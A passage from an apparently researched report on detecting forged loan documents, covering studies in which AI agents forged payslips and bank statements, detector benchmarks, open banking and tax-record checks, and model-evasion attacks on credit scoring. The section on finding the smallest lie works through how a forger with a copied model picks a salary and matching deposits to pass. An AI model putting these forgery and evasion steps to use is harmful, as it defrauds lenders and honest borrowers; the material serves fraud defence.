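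Three people are too few to represent a profession, and each saw a different package. Because every file was forged, the study can't show how often the reviewers would have suspected honest applicants. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours. For the largest package, that allows between 77 seconds and four minutes per file. An underwriter accountable for bad loans may check more carefully. The authors are also linked to Scam.ai, which develops fraud detection software and would benefit from evidence that people miss forgeries.

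The study is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do. Three versions of each of the 47 documents would make 141 files, and 134 passed the team's checks. The reviewers' notes contain no valid complaint about how any of the edited text looked.

### How image detectors work

Software can look for traces too faint for a reviewer to see. A camera sensor leaves a pattern of noise across a photograph, and JPEG compression leaves a regular grid. An altered patch may interrupt either one. Gardella (2025), in *Scanned documents forensics*, uses a colour flaw that scanning leaves on genuine characters but not on characters inserted afterwards. AI generators also leave statistical traces in the pixels they produce.

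Developers train a detector on genuine and artificial images until it can tell them apart. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) passed 46,000 photographs of real documents through the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds a picture. Each rebuilt copy has nearly the same words and layout as the original, which encourages the detector to learn the generator's traces rather than the page's content. The trained detector scores each new image, and the lender flags those above a chosen threshold.

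Most detectors were trained on photographs of people, objects and scenery. Many examine only a square from the middle of the image, which on a document may be mostly blank paper. Fu and colleagues compared 25 squares from each image and found that the evidence was less evenly spread in documents than in ordinary photographs. For most detectors, it was strongest in the squares with the densest text.

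They also used the same generators to make artificial versions of 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs, and set each detector to flag 5% of genuine images. The detector that did best on documents caught 59% of the artificial documents and 73% of the artificial versions of ordinary photographs.

### Results by kind of forgery

The same team made about 27,000 document images with 13 AI models for a larger benchmark, AIGDoc. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged an AUC of 0.767. The team's own detector scored 0.748 when it examined the middle of the page and 0.842 when it examined the densest text. Also training it on documents raised the average to 0.906.

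The averages hide large differences between kinds of forgery. In the table, a "born-digital" page is one that began as an electronic file and was never photographed or scanned, like most downloaded bank statements.

| Kind of forgery | PROBE | Examines dense text | Also trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page generated | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Photographed page, edited | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
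| Born-digital page, edited | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

An AUC of 0.01 means that PROBE nearly always rated the genuine page as more suspicious than the forged one. Fu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained mainly on camera pictures don't work well on digital pages. A lender could reverse PROBE's scores for such pages, but would be relying on an unexplained pattern. The document-trained detector's 0.56 is an average of 0.99 for one editing tool and 0.13 for another.

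Results for generated pages also depended on which generator made them. The document-trained detector scored at least 0.94 on pages from four generators but 0.65 on pages from Google's Nano Banana 2. Because forgers choose which generator to use, a detector's worst result is a better guide for a lender than its average.

Small edits to numbers are especially relevant to lending. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used two commercial AI editors to change one number, such as a price or date, on each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The change typically covered 0.9% of the image. They then tried three detectors without any further training:

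| Detector | AUC on its usual kind of test | AUC on AI-edited numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, built for photographs | 0.96 | 0.751 |
| DocTamper, built for documents | 0.98 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the image | not given | 0.509 |

The researchers conclude that automated detectors can't distinguish the AI-edited values. This overstates the result for TruFor, which did much better than guessing. A detector trained on such edits might do better still, and the researchers released 3,249 of the images for that purpose.

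But a good AUC doesn't guarantee useful flags, because it measures only how well a detector ranks items. In *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on eight sets of documents. Some ranked altered pixels well (AUC of 0.76 or more) but marked almost none of them correctly at the standard threshold of 0.5. Alterations covered 0.27% to 4.17% of the pixels in these documents, compared with the 10% to 30% typical of the photographs used to develop such detectors, so the scores for altered areas were often too low to cross the threshold.

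In the cases Zhao and colleagues examined, choosing a new threshold from ten images of the relevant kind closed 39% to 55% of the gap to the best possible threshold. A lender that buys a detector should therefore set the threshold using its own documents. The researchers warn that all eight datasets predate generative AI editing, so their results mostly concern older forgery methods.

Simiao Ren, first author of the reviewer study, also worked on AIForge-Doc, DOCFORGE-BENCH and *GPT4o-Receipt* (2026), a dataset and human study of AI-generated receipts. Much of the evidence that existing checks fail therefore comes from people connected to one company that sells an alternative. AIGDoc, from a separate group at Chinese universities and Baidu, supports the same general conclusion.

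### Identity cards and liveness checks

Laws restrict copying and altering real identity cards, so researchers often invent their own. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed 362 plastic cards with real people's faces and made-up details, then photographed each with two phones and scanned it. They used AI tools to swap faces or change text in the images.

The team set the thresholds of four existing detectors to let through 10% of forgeries on one group of cards, then tested the detectors on other images. The best, MMFusion, let through 4% of forgeries but rejected 48% of genuine cards. TruFor rejected 62% of genuine cards, and the other two rejected more than 92%. MMFusion's overall AUC was 0.944, so much of its error came from a threshold that didn't suit the new cards.

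MMFusion's AUC was above 0.99 for altered text but only 0.615 for swapped faces. According to Korshunov and colleagues, this is because the text edits resembled cut-and-paste edits, which MMFusion had learned to recognise, while the face-swapping tool blurred the edges of the new face into the card.

Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, tried examining each field of these cards separately. Their software finds the face, name and dates, enlarges or shrinks each to a standard size, and estimates the probability that each is genuine. The card as a whole gets the lowest of these estimates:

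$$P_{\text{card}}=\min\left(P_{\text{face}},\,P_{\text{name}},\,P_{\text{birth date}},\dots\right)$$

This rule prevents one forged field from being lost in an average with several genuine ones. The method did much better than a detector the team trained on whole cards, which was close to guessing. But when set to catch 90% of forgeries, the method still flagged many genuine cards as forged.

| What the forger changed | AUC | Genuine cards wrongly flagged |
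|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.834 | 43% |
| Text | 0.926 | 27% |
| Both | 0.837 | 47% |

When people marked the text fields by hand, the AUC for altered text rose to 0.998, so locating the text exactly was much of the difficulty. The detector had also trained on cards from the same dataset, and unfamiliar cards would probably be harder. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested publicly available models on artificial cards that were new to them. Even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the forgeries under strict settings.

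Liveness checks can test for a physical card as well as a living person. Das and colleagues distinguish presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake, from injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera, for example by replacing the video feed in a selfie check. Software can detect some presentation attacks from the wavy patterns that appear when a camera films a screen. Injected images may lack these patterns, and an ordinary upload doesn't prove that a picture came directly from an untampered device.

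### Traces inside a PDF

An image detector may find little in an edited PDF, because the file can keep the issuer's fonts and contain no AI-generated pixels. Software can instead examine the file's revision history, fonts and metadata (stored information about when and how a program made the file).

The difficulty is that an odd feature in one bank's statements may be normal in another's. El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026), in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, deal with this by building a profile, or fingerprint, of each issuer from documents known to be genuine. If $R$ is that set of documents and $\phi(d)$ is the set of fonts in document $d$, the profile includes

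$$\text{allowed fonts}=\bigcup_{d\in R}\phi(d),\qquad \text{required fonts}=\bigcap_{d\in R}\phi(d)$$

A new file is suspicious if it has a font outside the first set or is missing any font in the second. The profile also records the largest number of revisions and whether any genuine file has a modification date. If an issuer digitally signs each file after creating it, a second revision is normal but a third is suspicious.

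Each broken rule has a score from 0 to 100, and each group of rules, such as those for fonts, takes its highest score $s_i$. With $w_i$ as the weight of each group, the file's total is

$$S=\max\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\;0.9\,\max_i s_i\right)$$

The second term prevents low scores on other clues from hiding a decisive one. In one test, a forged file scored 85 for metadata that named an editing program and 65 for an unfamiliar font. The weighted average was only 37.9, but the second term was $0.9\times 85=76.5$, which put the file in the "falsification" band (above 69). Files that score above 49 and up to 69 are labeled "suspicious" and go to a person.

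The team tested the method on artificial French sick-leave certificates from two invented issuers. All the forgeries involved the date or the QR code that a recipient can scan to verify the certificate.

| Change to the certificate | Flagged | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| None (genuine) | 0 of 60 | |
| Date edited, change added to the end of the file | 60 of 60 | Font and extra revision |
| Date edited, whole file exported again | 60 of 60 | Font and metadata |
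| Date edited, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | Font |
| QR code removed | 60 of 60 | Missing code |
| QR code replaced | 60 of 60 | Wrong web address |
| Date edited with the page's own font, metadata restored | 0 of 60 | Nothing |

Without the fingerprints, the software gave all 420 files the same score, so it couldn't separate genuine certificates from forged ones. The perfect results are weaker evidence than the number of files suggests, because the rules gave the same outcome to every file of the same kind from the same issuer. The 300 successes amount to ten distinct cases, five techniques for each of two issuers. El Jakani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't estimate how well the method would work on real documents.

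The technique that escaped detection is also the closest to what AI agents did in the reviewer study, where the edits kept the issuers' fonts. However, those agents left the original holder's name in the bookmarks of some payslips, which no reviewer mentioned. Software that searched the whole file for names would have found it.

Digital signatures offer stronger evidence, but researchers showed in 2019 and 2021 that attackers could change what some signed PDFs displayed while the signature still appeared valid. Lenders therefore need signature-checking software that detects these attacks.

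Fingerprints would suit large banks and payroll companies, because a lender receives many of their documents. The lender would have to build each profile from reference copies supplied by the issuer or another trusted source, since applicants' uploads could include forgeries. It would probably have no profile for a small garage that prints its own payslips. When an issuer updates its software, its new files may trigger false alarms until the lender updates the profile.

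An honest applicant who photographs a statement or prints it to a new PDF can erase the evidence lenders use to check the file. Lenders should therefore ask for the original download and not treat a copy as a sign of fraud.

### Comparing the documents in a package

Reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study found mismatches within a file much more often than mismatches between files. None of them noticed that the account numbers on payslips did not match those on bank statements. A package of 47 files contains 1,081 pairs, far more than anyone would compare by eye, but software can extract the identifiers and check every pair.

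| Check | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The name and address agree across documents | The applicant has married or moved |
| The payslip and bank statement show the same account | The applicant has several accounts, or the issuers hide different digits |
| Take-home pay reaches the account | The employer splits the payment between accounts |
| The year-to-date total rises by each month's pay | Payroll has corrected an earlier error |

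Helen Marsh earns £3,500 a month before tax, so her total pay for the tax year so far should rise from £10,500 on June's payslip to £14,000 on July's. If a forger changes July's pay to £5,000 but forgets to update the running total, the total still rises by only £3,500. Software can detect this mismatch between the payslips without identifying which figure is false.

*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines such reasoning with a search for visual flaws. The model looks for odd lettering and contradictions in the text, then checks each kind of evidence against the other. In one example, a baseball card gives a batting average of .381, but 135 hits in 480 attempts is an average of .281. The card also implies that the player turned professional at age five.

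The researchers report that DocShield beat GPT-4o by 23.4% on the T-IC13 benchmark, using a standard measure of accuracy. But T-IC13 consists of photographs of shopfronts and signs, so the result is weak evidence of how well DocShield detects forged payslips. A lender also doesn't need a language model to check a running total, since ordinary software can add the figures without mistakes.

These checks catch careless forgeries but can't prove that a package is genuine, because a forger can run the same checks before submitting the files and correct whatever they find.

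### Why most flags can be false

When forgery is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, just as they can in a search for hidden instructions. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications and 1,000 of them (1%) contain a forged document. A detector that catches 90% of these flags 900 applications. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest applications, it raises 4,950 false alarms. Only about 15% of the 5,850 flagged applications then contain a forgery.

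If $\pi$ is the share of applications with a forgery, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{forged}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The next table changes these assumptions one at a time. Its second and third rows use detection and false alarm rates from the tests of photographed documents and identity cards.

| Forged | Caught | False alarm rate | Forged and flagged | Honest and flagged | Flags that are right |
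|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 59% | 5% | 590 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 27% | 900 | 26,730 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |

Lowering the false alarm rate helps most, but at any given level of accuracy the lender can do this only by raising the threshold, which means missing more forgeries. Lenders also don't know the true value of $\pi$, because they don't discover every forgery.

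Vendors may quote a false alarm rate per file, while an applicant submits several. If Marsh uploads a passport, three payslips and three bank statements, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine files, the chance that it flags at least one of hers is

$$1-0.95^7\approx 30\%$$

This assumes that the errors are independent. If the same odd feature appears in all three payslips, the detector may flag all of them or none, and the chance of at least one error in the whole package will be lower. If errors are independent, the lender would need an error rate of about 0.7% per file to keep the rate at 5% per application.

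A second check can remove many false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, both checks flag 810 forged and about 248 honest applications, so 77% of the applications still flagged are forged. But the second check misses 90 forgeries that the first one caught. Two image detectors may make the same mistakes on a blurred photograph, so a different kind of check, such as comparing salary with deposits, would be a better second test.

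### What to do with a flag

In the first example, refusing every flagged applicant would turn away 5.5 honest people for each forger, so a lender should treat a flag as a reason to investigate. If an undetected forgery costs £10,000 on average, each flagged application carries an expected loss of about £1,540, which easily justifies a £30 review.

The reviewer needs to know what caused the flag. A score of 0.83 gives them nothing to check, and the experiment with loan reviewers suggests that examining the page by eye won't help much. TrustPaper's reports are more useful because they show the value found beside the expected value, such as three revisions where genuine files have at most two. The reviewer can then look for an ordinary explanation.

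If doubts about the document remain, the lender can ask the applicant for the original download or an explanation of the mismatch, without accusing them of fraud. It can then confirm the disputed fact with the bank or employer. The lender should add the outcome to the detector's records and use it to adjust the threshold and stop flagging harmless features.

The lender pays for this work, which takes 1,950 hours for 5,850 flags at 20 minutes each, or slightly more than one full-time job if the applications arrive over a year. But honest applicants bear much of the burden of a false flag. They have to find more paperwork and wait, and someone buying a home may lose it to another buyer. Applicants the lender wrongly refuses may never learn that a detector caused the refusal.

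Mistaken delays and refusals probably fall most heavily on honest people with unusual paperwork, such as employees of small firms, people with several jobs and those who have only paper statements. The lender may not notice, because borrowers it wrongly refuses go elsewhere and, unlike missed forgeries, don't show up in its losses. To measure the harm, it would have to record how many flagged applicants proved honest, how long they waited and which kinds of document caused the delay.

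## Checking documents against their source

Source verification means getting a fact from the bank, employer or tax office that holds it, instead of from the applicant's copy. Suppose a forger changes the monthly salary on Helen Marsh's bank statement from £2,810 to £3,780. A lender that relies on the statement has to decide whether it is genuine. If her bank sends the figure directly, the lender gets £2,810 and can ignore the statement, so better AI editing doesn't help the forger.

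The remaining dangers are that someone other than Marsh controls her account, or that the bank's record accurately shows a payment that was never wages.

### Bank data shared with consent

Open banking rules require banks to share a customer's data when the customer asks. A check on Marsh's salary would work like this:

1. Marsh tells the lender which bank receives her salary.
2. The lender's software sends her to that bank's own app or website, where she logs in. The lender never sees her password.
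3. She chooses which accounts to share and for how long.
4. The bank issues a token, a digital key that opens only those accounts and stops working when her consent ends.
5. The lender's software presents the token, and the bank sends the transactions.

An older method, screen scraping, also gets data from the bank, but the customer has to give their bank password to another company, whose software logs in and copies the page. The Australian Treasury has announced that it intends to move towards banning screen scraping.

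Australia's version of open banking is the Consumer Data Right (CDR), which also covers energy companies. In March 2025, 101 banks and energy retailers shared data through it, according to the Australian Treasury (2025). Another 39 firms were accredited to receive data, and 160 more received it as their representatives. Non-bank lenders are now joining, starting with their rates and fees in November 2026, according to *Non-bank lenders brought into open banking regime from November* (Martin, 2026).

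However, few customers use the system. Barnes (2026), in *ATO data sharing in CDR is key to fighting fraud, majors say*, reports around 1.3 million users, about one Australian in twenty, and quotes a Westpac executive who called take-up "extremely low".

The transfer usually takes seconds. Australian banks can't charge for the data that the law makes them share, though a lender still has to pay for its own connection or for a go-between. The Adviser's *Calls mount to use ATO data in open banking to reduce fraud* describes repeated errors in the data on home loan products, including wrong interest rates. These errors were not in customers' transactions, so they are weak evidence against using the system to check income.

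No one seems to have published a measurement of how much loan fraud open banking prevents. A survey from NextGen, a company that sells lending technology, measured lenders' interest in using it. The survey covered 132 Australian lending professionals, and 88% of lenders were looking to use open banking to verify income, The Adviser reported.

Bank data also shows only the applicant's net pay. A deposit of £2,810 could come from a salary of £42,000 or from a higher salary with large pension contributions. To learn her gross pay, the lender needs a payroll or tax record.

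### Payroll and employer records

A lender can check a payslip against the employer's payroll record, which shows gross pay, deductions and usually the date the job began. It can ask for the record from the employer, the company that runs the employer's payroll, or a verification firm that collects records from many employers. If the lender telephones the employer, it should look up the number independently, because someone who invents an employer can print a friend's number on the payslip.

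Electronic lookups best cover people who work for large organisations with connected payroll systems, and they can return an answer at once. A small employer, such as a garage, may have to answer by phone or email, which can take days and uses staff time on both sides. Verification firms set their own prices, and there is no well-known measurement of how these checks affect fraud.

Blake Buchanan, who runs an Australian network of brokers, said that some would-be fraudsters pay for payroll software subscriptions to generate "legitimate" payslips (Martin, 2026, *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*). Because the software produced these payslips, its records will match them, so a payroll company can also confirm a false job. Buchanan said that brokers catch these cases by comparing the payslips with bank statements, tax office records and other sources.

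Tax offices often hold payroll data too. The Australian Banking Association (2025) cites British employment checks that use the tax authority's payroll records. It wants similar access in Australia, where employers report wages to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) each payday.

### How American lenders get tax records

Since 2006, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a service that lets lenders check a borrower's income against tax records. The lender sends a request form, and the borrower consents by signing it or by approving the request in an online IRS account. The IRS then sends the lender, or a company acting for it, a transcript summarising the borrower's tax return or reported wages.

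The IRS says each transcript costs $4 and promises delivery within hours for online requests and two to three business days for faxed ones. *The 4506-C Problem*, by Certified Credit, a company that serves lenders, says delivery typically takes one to two weeks. TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Improve and Secure the Income Verification Express* (2023), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that trouble with a new processing system pushed the wait to a peak of 502 hours, or about three weeks, compared with a goal of 72 hours.

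Many lenders use it anyway. The IRS processed 15.4 million requests in the 2021 fiscal year and 8.3 million in 2022, probably because a refinancing boom ended. The IRS's *2025 Supporting Statement 1545-1872* (2025) estimates that people will file about 5.3 million forms a year and take 55 minutes to complete each one. The time spent on a form would then cost more than the $4 fee.

The American service shows that a tax office can supply lenders with income records on a large scale. The audit examined the service's speed and security but not its effect on bad loans, so it doesn't show how much fraud the service prevents. Tax returns also go out of date. If a borrower lost her job in March 2026, her 2025 return wouldn't show it.

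### Australia's argument over tax office data

Australian lenders can't get the same records. AAP reports that the law bars the tax office from giving a borrower's information to a bank, even on request. Borrowers have to collect their own tax documents and pass them on, which gives them a chance to change the figures. *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR* (Tchetchenian, 2026) describes a November submission in which the Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia (MFAA), a brokers' body, made this argument. The MFAA said the Consumer Data Right (CDR) already covers balances, transactions and existing debts, but doesn't consistently supply the income and tax information that lenders need.

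The idea is older than the current AI tools. iTnews' *CBA backs bank push for access to tax data* reports that Macquarie, and then Commonwealth Bank, proposed letting applicants consent to share their tax data once, for a single loan. The campaign grew after Commonwealth Bank reported its suspect loans in 2026. Five industry groups, including the Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia (MFAA), asked the Treasurer to add tax returns and notices of assessment (the tax office's statement of a person's taxable income and tax) to the Consumer Data Right (CDR).

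The government has moved slowly towards letting lenders get ATO data through the CDR. Its 2026–27 budget set aside A$62 million over two years to widen participation in the CDR and explore how taxpayers could share ATO data, according to The Adviser's *Budget backs ATO data sharing in CDR push*. In August, a Senate committee's interim report recommended including the data in the CDR, according to Broker Daily's *Senate inquiry backs ATO data sharing in CDR*. As of early December 2026, lenders still couldn't get it this way.

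Banks have presented the change as an answer to AI forgery, but there is little evidence for that. Barnes reports that Westpac's chief economist, Luci Ellis, told a Senate hearing in July that the proposal aimed to head off a problem that could grow, and wasn't about the system as it stands now. Banks would also save money on processing. In NextGen's survey, 63% of lenders cited faster approvals as a benefit of open banking data. Still, a direct tax record would defeat an edited payslip whether or not the forger used AI, so the case for the change doesn't depend on how common AI forgery is.

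Brokers mostly agree with the banks. Both main broker associations support checks that use digital data with the client's consent, as Martin (2026) reports in *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*. The smaller one, the Finance Brokers Association of Australia, adds that such tools should complement a broker's judgement, not replace it.

### What a digital signature proves

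A lender can also check a document without contacting anyone if the issuer signed it digitally. The issuer's software first reduces the document $d$ to a short fingerprint, $H(d)$, that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a secret private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature $s$. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

$$s=\text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\,H(d)),\qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\,H(d),\,s)=\text{true}$$

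If a forger changes £3,500 to £5,000 on a signed payslip, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. The forger would need the issuer's private key to make a new signature that passes.

A valid digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that nobody has changed that content since. A certificate, issued by a company that checks identities, links the key to a name. But a forger could set up a company with a plausible name, get a certificate for it and sign false payslips, so the lender has to check both that the signature is valid and that the signer is the bank or employer it expected. Its signature-checking software also has to catch anything added to the PDF after signing.

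The signature doesn't prove that the salary is true, that Marsh still has the job or that the person who uploaded the file is Marsh. A missing signature doesn't prove fraud either, because a printed or photographed copy loses it. It is suspicious only if the lender knows that the issuer signs every file and the lender has asked for the original download. French tax notices partly avoid this problem by printing a barcode that contains key figures and a signature covering them, so a lender can check the signature on a paper copy.

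A lender can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second and at almost no cost, but only if the bank or employer signed the document.

### Credentials in a digital wallet

A verifiable credential is a signed set of facts that a person keeps in a digital wallet app. It improves on a signed PDF in two ways. First, the issuer can tie it to a private key stored on Marsh's phone. When she applies for a loan, the lender sends a random number, and her phone signs it with that key. Someone with only a copy of the credential can't produce that signature. Second, she can reveal only some of the facts, such as her income but not her home address.

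The lender doesn't have to contact the issuer, so a tax office that issued the credential wouldn't need to learn about the loan application.

The first use of digital wallets is to prove identity. European Union law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026, and from late 2027 banks must accept it from customers who choose to use it to identify themselves online. The law also sets a minimum list of facts that wallet credentials must be able to draw from public records. The list includes age, address and professional qualifications, but not income. Australia's Digital ID also proves identity but not income. The Australian Banking Association cites Singapore's Myinfo as going further, because citizens can use it to share verified data on government benefits, as well as identity data, with banks.

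For most lenders in 2026, a wallet could replace the photograph of Marsh's passport sooner than it could replace her payslip. That would help against invented and stolen identities, but not against a real borrower who exaggerates her salary.

### When a genuine record misleads

A criminal who has taken over Marsh's bank login can approve a data request in her name. The lender then receives accurate information about Marsh but pays the loan to someone else. Tax records have the same weakness. Harney describes how criminals in 2015 used personal data stolen elsewhere to pass the IRS's identity checks and reach the files of more than 334,000 taxpayers. They got in through a service for taxpayers, not the one for lenders.

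TIGTA found that the lenders' service had wrongly issued 7,619 transcripts for 6,012 people whose accounts carried an identity theft marker. These were a tiny share of the millions of transcripts issued, and the audit identified a risk of disclosure, not proven thefts. But the IRS already knew these people were in danger, and its managers rejected two recommended changes, including one that would have helped taxpayers notice unauthorised access.

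Criminals could also pose as a firm permitted to receive data. Australian banks warned of this before the CDR began, according to iTnews' *Banks slam weak privacy, security settings for consumer data and open banking*.

In other schemes, the right person gives consent and the records are real, but the job is fake. Christa Malkin of AFG, a large Australian broker network, told Martin that "salary staging" uses real transactions that only careful questioning will expose. Suppose a friend's company pays Marsh £3,780 a month and she returns the money in cash. The company can use the same £3,780 to pay her again the next month, so after six months her bank would accurately report £22,680 in deposits, though the scheme needed only one month's money.

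A tax record makes this more expensive. To support a salary of £60,000, the company would have to report £18,000 a year more than Marsh's true pay. At current UK rates, that adds about £6,400 to her tax and national insurance and £2,700 to the company's contributions. If the lender allows four and a half times income, she could borrow £81,000 more. A borrower who only wants a slightly larger flat might not pay the extra £9,100 for that, but a gang that never intends to repay might. The company could also avoid the tax by reporting the wages and closing before it pays.

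| Deception | Bank data | Payroll record | Tax record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited payslip or statement | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Payslip from a paid payroll subscription, with no job | Exposes it, because no wages arrive | Can confirm it | Exposes it, unless someone reports the wages |
| Friend's monthly payments described as salary | Can confirm it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Shell company that pays and reports wages | Confirms it | Confirms it | Confirms it |
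| Accountant files an inflated return for a self-employed borrower | May expose it, if takings are too low | Usually no record | Confirms it |

The suspect loans in Operation Claw suggest that the harder cases in this table matter in practice. AUSTRAC found false income streams, and offshore or third-party money used to complete purchases and make repayments, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026). Bank records of such payments would be genuine. It isn't publicly known how many of the suspect loans involved real deposits and how many relied on forged papers, so the share that tax office data would have stopped can't be worked out from public information. Malkin told Martin that digital data can verify an applicant's figures and still leave out part of the story.

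To test an applicant's story, a lender has to look beyond that one applicant. It can check where a salary came from and whether the money went straight back to the payer, or ask why several borrowers with the same accountant all work for the same newly formed company. Mortgage Professional's *Regulator presses banks to tighten checks after mortgage fraud claims* reports that Australian industry groups have also asked for better access to the company register. The register would show a company's age and directors, but not whether it has any customers.

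### The case against making the checks compulsory

If source checks are optional, forgers can keep sending documents. But the checks still help, because every honest applicant who uses them leaves a smaller pile of documents to examine. If $\pi$ is the share of all applications with a forgery and $t$ is the share of honest applicants who let the lender check the source, then

$$\text{forged share of the remaining pile}=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

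The table uses the earlier example of a lender that receives 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them forged. The lender's detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of honest applications. Every forger is assumed to avoid the source check.

| Honest applicants who use the source check | Honest applications still on documents | Forged share of those on documents | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
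| 0% | 99,000 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 5% | 94,050 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 80% | 19,800 | 4.8% | 48% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 17% | 78% |

A voluntary check would barely help if take-up stayed near Australia's current level, but at 80% it would make the detector far more useful. The detector would then stop 900 of the 1,000 forgers and send only 990 honest people for a second look. Refusing everyone who still sends documents would stop all 1,000 forgers but also turn away 19,800 honest people.

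Many of those 19,800 would have no choice. Cash earners may have no record that covers all their income. Someone who became self-employed last year may not have filed a return yet, and a recent immigrant's records may be abroad. Others don't have a smartphone or can't manage an online account. Victims of identity theft could also be excluded, because IRS staff must reject requests for accounts with a theft marker. Direct records can also widen access to credit. The Australian Banking Association argues that benefit payment data would let lenders count stable benefits as income and lend to more low-income households.

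Privacy is the other objection. A year of bank transactions can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and union membership to a lender that only wanted to know her salary. The Institute of Public Accountants (2025) argued that confidentiality is integral to the tax system and should be weakened only by specific legislation that sets out what may be shared, with whom and when. It was writing about wider proposals to relax tax secrecy in Australia, and sharing with consent is less intrusive than the disclosures it was discussing. But if every lender rejects applicants who won't share their data, a person who needs a mortgage can't freely refuse.

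Lenders could reduce the intrusion by asking for less information. The MFAA wants the government to start with the information that lending requires, not entire tax records. The tax office could share even less, confirming only that Marsh earned at least £42,000 last year. If an applicant has no usable records, the lender can call the employer, ask for original statements covering a longer period or offer a smaller loan. It can keep its most probing questions for large loans and unexplained mismatches.

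## Combined attacks, testing and legal duties

Many lenders still rely on documents, and an attacker who knows how the credit model works can decide exactly what those documents should say.

### Finding the smallest lie that works

Suppose an applicant earns £40,000 and wants to borrow £200,000. The lender's logistic regression puts the default risk at 6%, and the lender refuses anyone above 4%. The applicant could claim to earn £60,000, but that might look odd for their job. Someone who has copied the model by querying it can instead search for the easiest change to the application that would win approval. Researchers call this evasion, which means altering a model's inputs without changing the model itself.

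If $x$ is the true application, $x'$ the altered one and $\hat F$ the copied model, the search is

$$\min_{x'}\sum_{j\in A}c_j\,|x'_j-x_j|\quad\text{where}\quad \hat F(x')\le t,\quad x'_j=x_j\ \text{for } j\notin A,\quad x'\in P$$

Here $t$ is the lender's cutoff, and $A$ is the set of fields the applicant can alter. The value $c_j$ reflects how hard it is to change field $j$ and document the change. $P$ is the set of plausible applications, which excludes those where a 19-year-old claims to be a surgeon or the stated salary doesn't match the payslip.

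In log-odds, a risk of 6% is −2.75 and a risk of 4% is −3.18, so the applicant needs a reduction of 0.43. If the weight on the ratio of loan to income is 0.5, as in Helen Marsh's case, the ratio has to fall from 5 to about 4.14, which requires a salary of £48,300. The forged payslips would show £4,025 a month instead of £3,333, with matching deposits in the bank statements. Using the copied model, the forger can overstate the salary by £8,300 instead of £20,000, which is easier to believe but requires altering just as many documents.

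The same search also finds an honest option, borrowing £165,800 instead. A lender therefore can't treat every applicant who tries several figures as an attacker.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. Zeng and colleagues list several attacks that researchers designed on a substitute model and then used successfully on the real one, though these attacks targeted trading systems and fraud detectors, not credit models. A forger with a rough copy can leave a margin for error, for example by aiming for a risk of 3.5%, which would require a claimed salary of about £51,700.

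### An experiment on peer-to-peer loans

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured how much such changes hurt a credit model. They trained a logistic regression, a simple neural network and a transformer using nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. Their attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, the share of card limits in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode.

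The team scaled every number to run from 0 to 1. The simplest attack moves each alterable number by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the predicted risk $F$:

$$x'_j=x_j-0.1\cdot\text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

A second attack takes up to 40 smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. In a logistic regression the slopes never change sign, so both attacks ended in the same place and gave identical results. A third attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's boundary between good and bad loans, which is closest to what a careful forger wants. The last attack pushes randomly chosen fields to extreme values and resembles corrupted data more than fraud.

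The defence was adversarial training, in which the lender trains the model on 80% genuine and 20% altered applications, all labelled with their true outcomes. The table gives the transformer's AUC.

| Altered applications in the training data | No attack | Repeated steps | Smallest change | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Single step | 0.902 | 0.974 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
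| Repeated steps | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| Smallest change | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| Random extremes | 0.904 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| All four kinds | 0.904 | 0.974 | 0.913 | 0.876 |

The fall from 0.906 to about 0.87 came with a larger drop in the share of future defaulters that the undefended model flagged. It flagged 76% without an attack, 66% under the repeated-step attack and 60% under DeepFool.

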